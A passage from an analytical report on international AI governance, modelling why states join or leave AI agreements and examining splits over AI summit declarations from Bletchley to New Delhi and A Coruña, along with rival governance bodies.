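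Two leaders can offer rival club goods. Suppose the ten states now differ in their values, which lie along a line from 0 to 1. Leader A is at 0, leader B is at 1, and the other eight are evenly spaced between them. Each leader runs its own agreement, with the same safety rule but a different club good. Each agreement has its leader's values and, as in the six-state example, a state that joins loses w times the square of its distance from those values. It picks the better offer and joins if the club good minus this loss is at least 2.5. The example ignores what the club goods cost the leaders.

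If the offers are worth a and b, a state at position x is indifferent between them when a − b = w(2x − 1). The border between the blocs is therefore at x = ½ + (a − b)/2w, unless states near it prefer to stay out.

| A's offer | B's offer | Salience of values (w) | States with A | States with B | States outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
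| 5.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4.5 | 3.5 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

When the offers are equal, the states divide exactly according to their values, though none of them would have joined either agreement without the club good. Someone who saw only the membership lists would probably conclude that values had caused the split. But the states have the same motives in the third case, where A's richer offer attracts all eight of the other states and money appears to decide membership.

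A leader gains fewer states by improving its offer when values are more salient. When w is 2, A wins two states from B by adding 1 to its offer. When w is 8, the same increase wins only one state, which had previously stayed out. States in the middle dislike both sets of values, so they are the least likely to join either bloc when values are very salient. When values matter less, they are the first to change sides if one offer improves.

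In the first three cases all ten states follow the safety rule, so having two blocs does not reduce safety. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* similarly concludes that emissions would still fall if climate talks among the twenty or so largest emitters broke down into two or three competing treaties. These results are much less reassuring if the leaders compete by weakening their rules. A state deciding whether to join gains as much from a cut of 1 in the cost of compliance as from an extra 1 of club good, and the leader may give up less by offering the cut.

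### Depth against breadth

A leader that weakens its rules gives up depth to gain members. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) examined this trade-off in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, in response to scholars they call the managerial school. Those scholars had noticed that states mostly keep to their treaties, even where nobody punishes violations, and concluded that enforcement matters little.

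Downs and colleagues replied that states may comply because they sign treaties that require little of them. They compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music.

They illustrated the point with two states that each have tariffs of 100 percent. Both would gain from a joint reduction, but each would gain more in the short run by cheating. If one cheats, the other punishes it by returning to high tariffs for a time. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs a punishment lasting two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Even a permanent punishment can support a cut of only about 37 percent.

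An agreement can be deeper if it admits only states that will rarely want to break the rules. It gives up the contributions of the states it excludes but can set and enforce a higher standard. Downs and colleagues suggested this might explain why many deep agreements have few members, though they said they did not know whether states have to choose between depth and wide membership.

The broadest AI agreements are shallow. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) note in *Global AI governance* that fewer than a quarter of the states that adopted UNESCO's recommendation had worked with UNESCO on its policy tools, and the others faced no consequences. All G20 members support "fairness" in AI. The European Union applies that principle to facial recognition through bans, while China, citing social stability, permits systems that recognise ethnicity. Both can sign the same text because it does not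 specify which practice is fair.

Evidence from other fields suggests that the trade-off exists but is narrower than the tariff example implies. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2017) found in *Is There a 'Depth Versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?* that more specific obligations reduced participation in treaties, but monitoring and enforcement did not. Provisions for assistance and dispute settlement increased participation. The orchestra problem applies here too, since negotiators may include strong monitoring only where they already expect states to accept it.

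An agreement may also be able to start deep and broaden later. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argued that an organisation can reduce the trade-off between depth and breadth by starting with a small membership and admitting other states in sequence. They tested the idea on the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. By contrast, *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a model in which broad, shallow and short-lived agreements leave every country better off than narrow, deep and long-lived ones. Such agreements might suit AI, where rules written for one generation of models soon become outdated, but a short agreement also gives its members frequent chances to leave.

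### Using another forum or founding one

A dissatisfied state often has better options than putting up with an agreement or leaving it. It can go forum shopping, which means choosing the existing body most likely to give it the result it wants. Companies do this too. A company that dislikes one standards body's approach to AI can take its proposal to another. Roberts and colleagues list four organisations that have worked on AI standards: the International Organization for Standardization, the International Electrotechnical Commission, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and the International Telecommunication Union.

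States can also cite the prospect of another forum as a reason to stay out. Some have refused to ratify Council of Europe conventions because they had no part in drafting them, and have pressed for talks at the UN instead. Their objection may be sincere, but it also lets them avoid accepting or rejecting the rules.

If no existing forum suits them, dissatisfied states may create a rival one (competitive regime creation). According to Morse and Keohane, these states first try and fail to change the existing institution from within. If they have no outside option, nothing changes. If they have one and credibly threaten to use it, the institution will normally adapt to keep them. A rival body becomes possible when the institution does not believe the threat, or when a veto player (a state or bureaucracy that can block the change) prevents it from adapting.

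A rival body may therefore appear even when a compromise would have suited both sides. In the six-state example, the majority could have compensated the minority as long as w was below 12, but it had no reason to do so if it thought the minority was bluffing.

In the Kadi case, a European court struck down the rules that applied a UN asset freeze. The case involved a court rather than a new body, but it shows how an institution can misjudge a threat. In 2005 Denmark had proposed that an independent official review requests for removal from the sanctions list, but few people at the UN thought the Security Council would ever agree. In January 2008 an adviser to the European court warned in a published opinion that the rules violated basic rights. The Council created the post only in December 2009, a year after the court's ruling. Morse and Keohane infer that the Council had not taken the threat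 seriously enough.

The founders of a new body can choose its members, arrange the voting in their own favour, or give it a mandate that the old institution would not accept. They may also keep their seats in the old institution, because having an alternative gives them more bargaining power there. In health, donor governments, international organisations and private foundations set up bodies that challenged the World Health Organization's monopoly of authority, such as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria.

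Powerful states can more easily leave, stay out or found a rival body because they have the resources to make an alternative work. In AI, the United States and China can each supply partners with technology that most other countries cannot produce. A poorer state can rarely found a rival body alone, but having two possible suppliers gives it an outside option it would otherwise lack.

### Why AI makes cooperation harder

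Roberts and colleagues divide the obstacles to AI governance into first-order and second-order cooperation problems. First-order problems arise because states have no authority above them and cannot be sure what others intend or whether they will keep their word. These problems are severe in AI because governments believe it will bring economic and military advantage. The measures they take to get ahead reduce trust further. At the first UN Security Council meeting on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said that American export controls on chips were damaging the prospects for cooperation.

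International bodies have far more participants than they did after the Second World War, deal with more complicated issues and have been slow to adapt. Governments have responded by creating new bodies with overlapping mandates, which can weaken the authority of all of them. One result is forum shopping, in which states take an issue to the body most likely to favor them.

In one respect, AI should be easier to govern than health or climate, because so few states matter. Roberts and colleagues suggest that an agreement between China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. But having so few leading states also creates a problem that doesn't appear in the example of identical states.

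Suppose two of the ten states build most of the advanced models. Compliance by each leader gives every state a benefit of 4, and compliance by each of the other eight gives every state 0.25. If costs are proportional to these benefits, complying costs a leader 14 and each of the others 0.875. The total gain from full compliance is still 65, but each leader now gets 10 − 14 = −4, while each of the others gets 9.125. The leaders will refuse unless the others compensate them. A payment of 1 from each of the eight would let the leaders break even, though each of the eight would prefer the other seven to pay.

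The policies of the leading states fit this account reasonably well. Chatham House, the London think tank, argues that the United States has no incentive to restrict its AI industry through international agreements when it can regulate at home. Many countries of the Global South depend on American or Chinese technology and put access to it ahead of strict rules. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is consistent with this account because it commits neither government to any limits.

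AI also differs from pollution because a state that cheats may gain a lead that others cannot recover. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model this risk as part of a proposal to build tamper-resistant processors into AI chips, which would report or restrict how people use them. Two powers have an agreement that is worth 1 to each. If one cheats, the other abandons the agreement once it finds out, and they race. Winning the race is worth U, while losing it is worth 0. The race has a probability p of ending in a catastrophe that is also worth 0 to both. If it does not, the state that cheated first wins with probability q. Cheating does not pay as long as

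U × (1 − p) × q < 1

With U, the value of winning, at 1.5 and p at 0.1, the agreement holds if the first side to cheat has a less than 0.74 chance of winning. Quick detection keeps that chance close to one half, because the other side can respond before it falls far behind. If U is 2, the limit falls to 0.56, so cheating must be detected quickly for the agreement to hold.

The agreement is more stable when the race is more dangerous. By this inequality, a state never gains by cheating if p is greater than 1 − 1/U, which is one third when U is 1.5. Aarne and Petrie give the threshold as 1/U, but that does not follow from their condition. They admit that this result is unrealistic at the extreme, because a state almost certain to win could slow down and make the race less dangerous.

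The same calculation shows why a leading state may refuse to join. A state with an 80 percent chance of winning expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from the race, slightly more than the 1 it would get from the agreement. It would join if p were above one sixth or if its rival offered concessions worth at least 0.08.

These numbers are guesses. Aarne and Petrie also assume that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe, which makes the agreement look safer than it probably is. They concede that states would rather be defeated by other humans than destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3, the limit on q in the first case would drop from 0.74 to 0.68.

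All this depends on whether states can see what others are doing. Chatham House says China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) or to training processes. Without such access, a government may find it hard to tell whether a rival's data centre is training a forbidden model or running a permitted one.

Negotiators can sometimes avoid this problem by regulating something easier to check. In the 1970s, limits on how much oil tankers could discharge at sea had little success. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks instead, and compliance was almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. Downs and colleagues stress that better information was only part of the reason. Ports could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and a day's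 detention cost its operator about $20,000. In AI, advanced chips are likewise easier to check than training runs.

Even good monitoring involves a choice between two risks. If an agreement only monitors chips, a state that discovers cheating can respond at once, because its own chips have no technical restrictions, and this could start a sudden and dangerous race. If the chips enforce the rules, cheating is harder, but a state that finds a way around them competes against rivals whose chips remain restricted. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility could make governments less willing to sign.

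### Reputation and law

These models may underestimate how willing states are to keep agreements they could gain by breaking. Governments often do so, perhaps because they want others to trust them later or because they regard the law as binding. Downs and Jones describe reputation as essential to the dominant theory of how states cooperate without a central authority. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998) reviews the wider research, which revived as scholars questioned the realist view that power matters far more than law.

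Suppose that in the ten-state example, a state that breaks its promise suffers a reputational loss of r. A member that leaves an agreement of all ten now gets 9 − r instead of 9, so it stays if r is at least 2.5. But a state that never joined loses nothing, because it has broken no promise. Concern for reputation can therefore keep an existing agreement together without persuading outsiders to join. It may even deter them, because joining becomes harder to reverse. Most treaties also allow members to withdraw after giving notice, and a government that follows the procedure can say that it has kept its word.

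Legal obligation can also give states a reason to stay out. Roberts and colleagues expected states that ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention to write it into domestic law, and a government that then ignored it might face legal challenges in its own courts. States can avoid this risk by declining to ratify. By contrast, only reputation and political pressure hold signatories to the summit declarations on AI.

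The managerial school is more convincing about why states fail to comply. Its members blame vague treaties, governments that lack the means to carry them out, and social or economic changes beyond anyone's control. They recommend clearer dispute procedures, technical and financial help, and more transparency. Bernauer and colleagues found that assistance increases participation, which gives this view some support. The view also seems plausible for AI, since Chatham House reports that regulators mostly lack the computing power and staff to test advanced models themselves. A state in that position might break an agreement without gaining anything by doing so.

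Downs and colleagues accept part of the argument, saying that new technology, changes in prices, domestic political transitions and new ideas have produced more cooperation and compliance than all dispute resolution and enforcement combined. Their practical reservation is that governments have some idea of how to increase a penalty but know much less about how to change what other states want.

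## What triggered the splits in AI declarations from 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and early 2026, governments issued declarations at two series of AI summits, one on civilian uses and the other on military uses. These non-binding texts required little of governments, yet several refused to endorse them. There are too few cases for a statistical test, but many of the same governments considered successive texts, so it is possible to examine what had changed each time one dropped out. The possible triggers are a clause about values, more concrete commitments, a change of government, military rivalry and strain between allies.

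### The civilian summits

The first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, ended without a visible split. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined almost a year later. The participants warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and were especially worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

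Although the summit was about danger, its declaration also refers often to values, mentioning human rights three times, as well as fairness, privacy, bias and the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the UN's 2030 targets on matters such as poverty, health and equality. Countries could easily accept this wording because it required nothing specific of them. Each country could classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws, so the Chinese government could agree that human rights needed protection without accepting a European definition of them.

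At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the best-known promises came from companies. *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) reports that sixteen major AI companies signed voluntary commitments that included publishing their risk and safety protocols. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a separate statement, which China did not join.

France and India chaired the third summit, in Paris in February 2025. Three days before it opened, delegations received a nearly final text, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which no longer mentioned catastrophic harm. The statement praised the earlier summits' work on safety, but its own priorities included wider access to AI, jobs, the environment and avoiding market concentration. It called for a "global reflection" on many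 issues, including human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity, and reaffirmed a commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. A footnote limited the statement to civilian uses.

ThePrint counted 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union as signatories, while the Law Gazette counted 60 national governments. France, China and India signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

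The British government explained several times why it had refused to sign. Twycross (2025), a minister writing to a member of the House of Lords, said the government agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and said too little about the harder questions of national security. The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025) quotes a Downing Street spokesman who denied that the decision had anything to do with reported American objections to the wording. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

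Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* reported that the United States gave no immediate reason for not signing, and the Law Gazette reported that it declined to give any. The closest thing to an explanation is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: making American AI the global gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and ensuring that its growth benefits workers. The list includes both interests and values, but Vance did not connect either to a particular line of the declaration.

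A year later, in New Delhi, the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia, Iran and Israel all endorsed the same text. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The total changed slightly as endorsements came in, from 88 in The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), two days after the summit, to 91 in Vikaspedia's later *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the embassy's list.

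The organisers won this support with a very thin text. It contains no reference to human rights, gender, the SDGs, safety or risk. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, and the participants pledged to respect national sovereignty. In most of the substantive paragraphs they only "take note" of a charter, platform or playbook. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft from nine days before adoption that matches the final text almost word for word, so governments had apparently settled their differences before they arrived. The phrases they removed to do so are not public.

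### The military summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023), participants agreed to put the subject higher on the political agenda and promote further initiatives. Dutch foreign minister Hoekstra said in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023) that more than 60 countries had endorsed the text. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which was not invited.

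Sources disagree about who refused to sign at The Hague. Courthouse News reported that twenty countries attended without signing, while TechSpot reported that Israel was the only one. Hoekstra mentioned visitors from more than 80 countries, which fits the higher figure better.

The second military summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action". Officials described it as more action-oriented than the Hague text, according to Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) highlights human control over nuclear weapons, legal reviews of new weapons, and data management. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* mentions another clause, against using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition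 Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) counted 96 countries present, of which 61 signed and 30, including China, did not, leaving five unaccounted for.

In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present in A Coruña, Spain, signed "Pathways to Action" (REAIM, 2026). Neither the United States nor China signed. The text turns general principles into tasks for defence ministries, including testing systems for defined uses, keeping audit trails, reporting incidents, training operators before they use a system, and appointing an official responsible for AI. Many of the tasks are worded softly ("consider", "encourage", "promote"), and governments need to share information only where this is consistent with national security.

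RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) compares the declaration with the report of the Global Commission that the Netherlands had set up after the Hague summit. The commission had recommended a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. The declaration included none of these and dropped even the Blueprint's weaker nuclear clause.

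| Summit | States that endorsed | Major states missing | Main change in the text | Official reason reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 (military) | About 60 | Russia (no invitation) | First text, mostly a call for attention and dialogue | None |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 and the EU, later New Zealand | None of those attending | First text, on catastrophic harm, with references to human rights | – |
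| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 and the EU | China | Ministers' statement, alongside company commitments | None |
| Seoul, September 2024 (military) | 61 of 96 | China, Russia (no invitation) | Adds human control of nuclear weapons and more on legal reviews | None |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 to 60, the EU and the African Union | United States, United Kingdom | Drops catastrophic harm; adds gender equality, market concentration and the environment | UK: too little on governance and national security. US: none |
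| A Coruña, February 2026 (military) | 35 of 85, later 45 | United States, China, Russia, India | Adds audit trails, testing and incident reports; drops the nuclear clause | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 and the EU | None of the major powers | Drops human rights, gender, the SDGs and safety | – |

Counts taken on the last day of a summit overstate how many governments refused to endorse its declaration. RSIS counted 40 endorsements for A Coruña three weeks later, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45. At least ten governments were therefore slow to endorse it rather than opposed. That is still well below the 60 or so that endorsed each of the earlier military texts.

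### Values clauses

Wording about human rights does not by itself explain which countries refused to endorse a declaration. China accepted such wording at Bletchley and again in Paris, where the statement called for AI to be "human rights based". Both texts also mention the UN Sustainable Development Goals, yet the United States endorsed the Bletchley declaration and refused to endorse the Paris statement.

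The American government had changed in between. Later in 2025, in its *Explanation of vote* at the UN's disarmament committee, the United States dissociated itself from passages in sixteen resolutions because they referred to the SDGs, gender or the Pact for the Future, a 2024 declaration by UN members. The Paris declaration referred to all three, if one counts its mention of the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which mentioned none of them.

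This is the best evidence that particular phrases about values kept the United States from signing in Paris, but it is circumstantial. The explanation came months after the summit and was about other resolutions. The New Delhi drafters also departed from the Paris text by leaving out market concentration and the planned UN bodies, and by recognising the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". An administration hostile to regulation would have preferred the New Delhi text whatever it thought about gender.

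A values clause does little to explain Britain's refusal to sign, since the government did not object to the principles and signed a separate agreement on sustainability in Paris. It also doesn't explain the low number of signatures at A Coruña. The text there refers to human rights law, but nobody at the summit seems to have given that as the reason.

### More concrete commitments

The military series fits the idea that states leave as a text becomes more specific. By the counts at each summit's close, about 75 percent of the countries present signed at The Hague (60 of 80), 64 percent in Seoul and 41 percent in A Coruña. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document, according to a Reuters report on the Spanish summit carried by Asia Financial. Their discomfort makes some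 sense, because a promise to keep audit trails gives journalists and opposition politicians something to check. This is again the trade-off between depth and breadth, although none of these texts commits states to much.

But the pattern is less regular than it looks from the percentages. The text became more specific between The Hague and Seoul, yet the number of signatories hardly changed. The share that signed fell mainly because more countries attended. The large drop came in 2026, when much else had also changed. The A Coruña text also commits signatories to less on nuclear weapons than the Blueprint did. RSIS notes that nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals, so the omission should have made it easier for these states to sign.

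China's behaviour suggests that the nuclear clause mattered less than it first appears. In Seoul, the signatories promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons (Fortune, 2024). China did not sign, and GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) notes that the White House had earlier disclosed that China refused to make such a commitment. Yet two months later, in Lima, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. China still did not sign in 2026, when the clause was gone.

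This has several possible explanations. The Lima understanding covers decisions, which is narrower than "all actions", and it was a concession to Washington that Beijing could trade for something. China may also dislike the forum more than the clause. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* reported that China recommended working through the UN as early as the Hague summit. At the UN, a summit's hosts could not draft the text and choose who attended.

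The British government objected that the Paris text was not concrete enough, which is the opposite of what this trigger would lead us to expect. But Britain later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has even less on global governance and does not mention national security, and that casts doubt on the government's explanation.

### A change of government

The change from Biden to Trump in January 2025 is the simplest explanation for the American record. The United States endorsed every text in the table from Biden's term and refused two of the three from Trump's. At the time of the Paris summit, the new administration had been in office for three weeks and was eager to show it had broken with its predecessor. Vance told the audience there that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety".

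A change of government does not fully explain the refusals. The new government endorsed the New Delhi text, so what it objected to in the other two still needs explaining. Britain also changed government, in July 2024, but the new Labour government endorsed the military Blueprint two months later and the A Coruña text in 2026. China endorsed the Hague text in 2023 and refused its successor in 2024, although Xi was in power throughout.

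### Military rivalry

Military competition gives governments a reason to avoid limits on military AI. At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma". Governments want responsible restrictions but don't want to restrict themselves while adversaries move fast. The ten-state example in the previous section has the same structure. The United States and China have the most to lose from restraining themselves alone, and neither joined the A Coruña declaration.

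Military rivalry had not prevented the United States and China from both signing at The Hague, so it seems to matter only once a text has some content. It cannot explain the split in Paris, where the text did not apply to military uses, and it poorly explains China's absence from the ministers' statement in Seoul in May 2024, which was also civilian. Nor does it easily explain why Ukraine endorsed both the Blueprint and the A Coruña text. Ukraine is fighting a war in which both sides use AI, so few countries have a stronger military reason to avoid restrictions on it. But the document would hardly have stopped it from using drones, and perhaps Ukraine valued good relations with the European signatories more than avoiding restrictions.

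### Strain between allies

Many smaller states held back in A Coruña, which neither great-power rivalry nor the wording of the text explains very well. Delegates told Reuters that some countries hesitated to sign joint agreements because of tension between the United States and Europe and doubt about where it would lead. The RSIS commentary mentions fears that the United States might annex Greenland, a Danish territory, as well as the war in Ukraine and disputes over regulating large technology companies.

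Horowitz and Kahn suggest in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that a government unsure how its relations with Washington, or to a lesser extent Beijing, will develop may find it hard to endorse principles that a great power might later oppose. They add that both powers sent much smaller delegations to Spain than to South Korea. On this account, the smaller states had no objection to the text but were unsure how much signing it would harm their interests elsewhere.

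The list of signatories gives this some support. Five of the European Union's 27 members are missing from the Spanish ministry's list: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. The first four border Russia or its Kaliningrad exclave and rely heavily on American protection, so they had good reason to avoid annoying Washington and to want few limits on their use of military AI. Some of the five may also not have attended. Finland and Norway border Russia too, but both signed. Denmark, which had the most direct quarrel with the United States, also signed.

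Britain's relations with the United States may also explain its refusal in Paris better than the government's own account does. Britain stayed out in Paris, as did the new American administration, and both countries joined in New Delhi. Downing Street denied any connection, and Britain signed in A Coruña without the United States, so it did not always follow Washington. A desire for good relations during the administration's first month would fit all three decisions, but there is no direct evidence for it.

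### How the triggers coincide

The two summits of February 2026 come closest to a controlled comparison. The A Coruña summit ended on 5 February, and the New Delhi summit adopted its declaration on 19 February. The same governments were in power and the transatlantic quarrel was just as bitter, yet 87 states endorsed the New Delhi declaration and 35 endorsed the A Coruña text. Of the New Delhi endorsers, 48 are still missing from the official A Coruña list, including the United States, China, Russia and India. Only six states endorsed the A Coruña text but not the New Delhi declaration.

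A change of government and strain between allies therefore cannot explain the split on their own, since they were present at both summits. Something about the texts or their subjects must also have mattered. The A Coruña text was both military and more concrete, and no summit since 2025 has produced a concrete civilian text or a less concrete military one, so the effects of subject and concreteness cannot be separated. The causes are also hard to separate in Paris, where a new American government faced a text that combined values it objected to, an economic programme it did not want and a role for the UN.

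The triggers probably work in combination. References to the SDGs had no visible effect until a government that objected to them took office. China and the United States both joined a vague text on military AI despite their rivalry. In the six-state example, a new government can change both a state's distance from the text and the salience of the issue.

### Values against power and commercial interest

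The main dispute about these cases is whether values drive the splits. One side holds that common texts fail where governments disagree about what AI is for and how far the state should control it. AP's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* describes a widening three-way rift over the future of the technology, with the Trump administration favouring a hands-off approach. The other side thinks governments invoke values to defend power and profit. Csernatoni leans this way, describing a race among states, international organisations and technology companies to set standards that suit national and corporate interests.

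The Paris line-up does not fit the simplest version of the values argument, in which democracies oppose autocracies. China signed a statement calling for AI based on human rights, while two of the oldest democracies refused. Fox News (2025) quotes Vance promising that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship", and according to DW he warned that partnering with cheap foreign technology could chain a country to an "authoritarian master". If fear of authoritarian values had decided who signed, the United States would probably have supported a text on human rights and China would probably have resisted it.

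The split at the military summits does not neatly follow type of government either. According to RSIS, only three members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, had endorsed the Blueprint by January 2025. They were Singapore, the Philippines and Brunei, which is an absolute monarchy. Indonesia, a large democracy, had not endorsed it.

Commercial interests better explain the split in Paris. American companies lead the industry, so they had the most to lose from a campaign against market concentration. China had reason to welcome the statement's support for open models. A month earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released one for free, and shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia had fallen by 17 percent. France and India both want to catch up, so wider access suits them. Each of these governments could describe its position as a matter of principle, but that position also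 favoured its own companies.

But American interests were much the same a few months earlier, when the Biden administration was endorsing such texts. American companies already led the industry in 2023 and 2024, and the United States already had the strongest armed forces. If interests explain everything, the new government must have understood the same interests differently, which is hard to distinguish from a change in values.

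The American statement on disarmament also counts against treating values as a mere disguise. American diplomats objected to passages about gender in resolutions on regional security, where no AI agreement was at stake and no AI company stood to gain. The objection may have been meant for voters at home, but it was not a cover for the technology industry's interests.

The split at A Coruña supports the argument from power more clearly. The United States and China have very different political values, but both lead in military AI and they made the same choice. Both had signed the vaguer 2023 text, which imposed no requirements on their armed forces. Values may still have mattered for some other countries, since most of the 45 signatories are European and European governments tend to favour such rules. France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan signed despite having nuclear weapons, which suggests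 that military power does not prevent a country from signing once the nuclear clause is removed.

On balance, the record counts against the idea that democracies and autocracies form opposing camps over AI declarations. It suggests that values play a more limited role by helping determine which words a particular government finds unacceptable, and a change of government can quickly change those objections. Power seems to matter more where a text would affect armed forces. In Paris, values and power both predict the American refusal.

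Signatures alone cannot show whether national interests or values caused the splits. A government gives up almost nothing by endorsing a declaration, so China's signature on the Paris statement is weak evidence of what it believes about human rights, and an American refusal is likewise weak evidence of a serious conflict of interest. The United States and China could settle part of the question by publishing their reasons, although Britain's example suggests that those reasons would need checking against what each government signed next. A better test would be a summit declaration that kept the Paris statement's economic programme but removed its references to gender and the SDGs. If the United States still refused to sign, commercial interests would be the better explanation.

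## Rival institutions and their rules of membership

A government that refuses to endorse a declaration can change its mind at the next summit, as the United States did between Paris and New Delhi. Joining an organisation is harder to reverse. Members pay dues, send officials to work there and adopt technical standards, and their companies invest expecting the arrangement to last. Staff whose jobs depend on the organisation also have reason to keep it going. If each camp has its own organisation, the camps can stay divided even after their original dispute ends.

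In the six-state example, the two minority states leave together once w, the salience of the values clause, exceeds 9. If w later fell to 8, each would get about 2.4 inside the agreement and 2 outside, so both would return. But if they had founded their own organisation in the meantime, and abandoning it would cost each of them 1 in retraining, new equipment and lost contracts, they would return only if w fell below 6.75. Between 6.75 and 9, they would stay out over a dispute that would not have made them leave. If abandoning the organisation cost each of them 4, they would not return even if values stopped mattering.

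The cost of founding a new organisation can also delay a split. If it is 1 for each of the two minority states, they stay in the original agreement until w exceeds 11.25. Splits may therefore be rarer when they require a new organisation, but they should last longer.

This reasoning assumes that a state loses a lot by leaving an organisation and that it has to choose between the two. Neither assumption is obviously true of the AI bodies that governments have founded so far.

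### Bodies led by Western states

The OECD has the strictest entry rules. A country can join only if every existing member agrees, after a review that takes years and covers its commitment to democracy and the rule of law. Members pay dues that depend mainly on the size of their economies. In return they get shared data, policy advice and a say in the organization's standards. Countries can adhere to the OECD's AI principles without joining, as Brazil and Argentina have done.

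The panel that Canada and France proposed in 2018 became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in June 2020. The OECD hosts it, and since 2024 the two have worked as a single partnership. To join GPAI, countries must commit to developing AI in a way that respects human rights and democratic values. This requirement is fairly loose. India, Turkey, Serbia, Senegal and Brazil have all joined, and membership requires little of them beyond taking part in joint research and discussion.

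The G7's Hiroshima Process, which Japan began in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The OECD collects reports from companies on how they follow the code, so governments have almost no obligations under the process. It has lost some political attention. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but the texts that G7 leaders adopted at Évian in June did not mention the process. Instead, France invited the heads of AI companies to lunch with the leaders.

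The first members of the network of AI safety institutes were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members share methods for testing models and sometimes run tests together.

The network's purpose has changed along with its members' politics. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on crime and national security. Four months later, the US Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its own name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

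The new names may have helped keep the United States in the group, since an administration that disliked talk of "AI safety" could still take part in measurement. But CAISI has a smaller role at home than its place in the network suggests. It has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Under Trump's executive order of June 2026, however, the Treasury and two security agencies lead the scheme for pre-release access to models, and CAISI's parent agency is only consulted. Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether the scheme will connect to CAISI's tests.

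### The World AI Cooperation Organization

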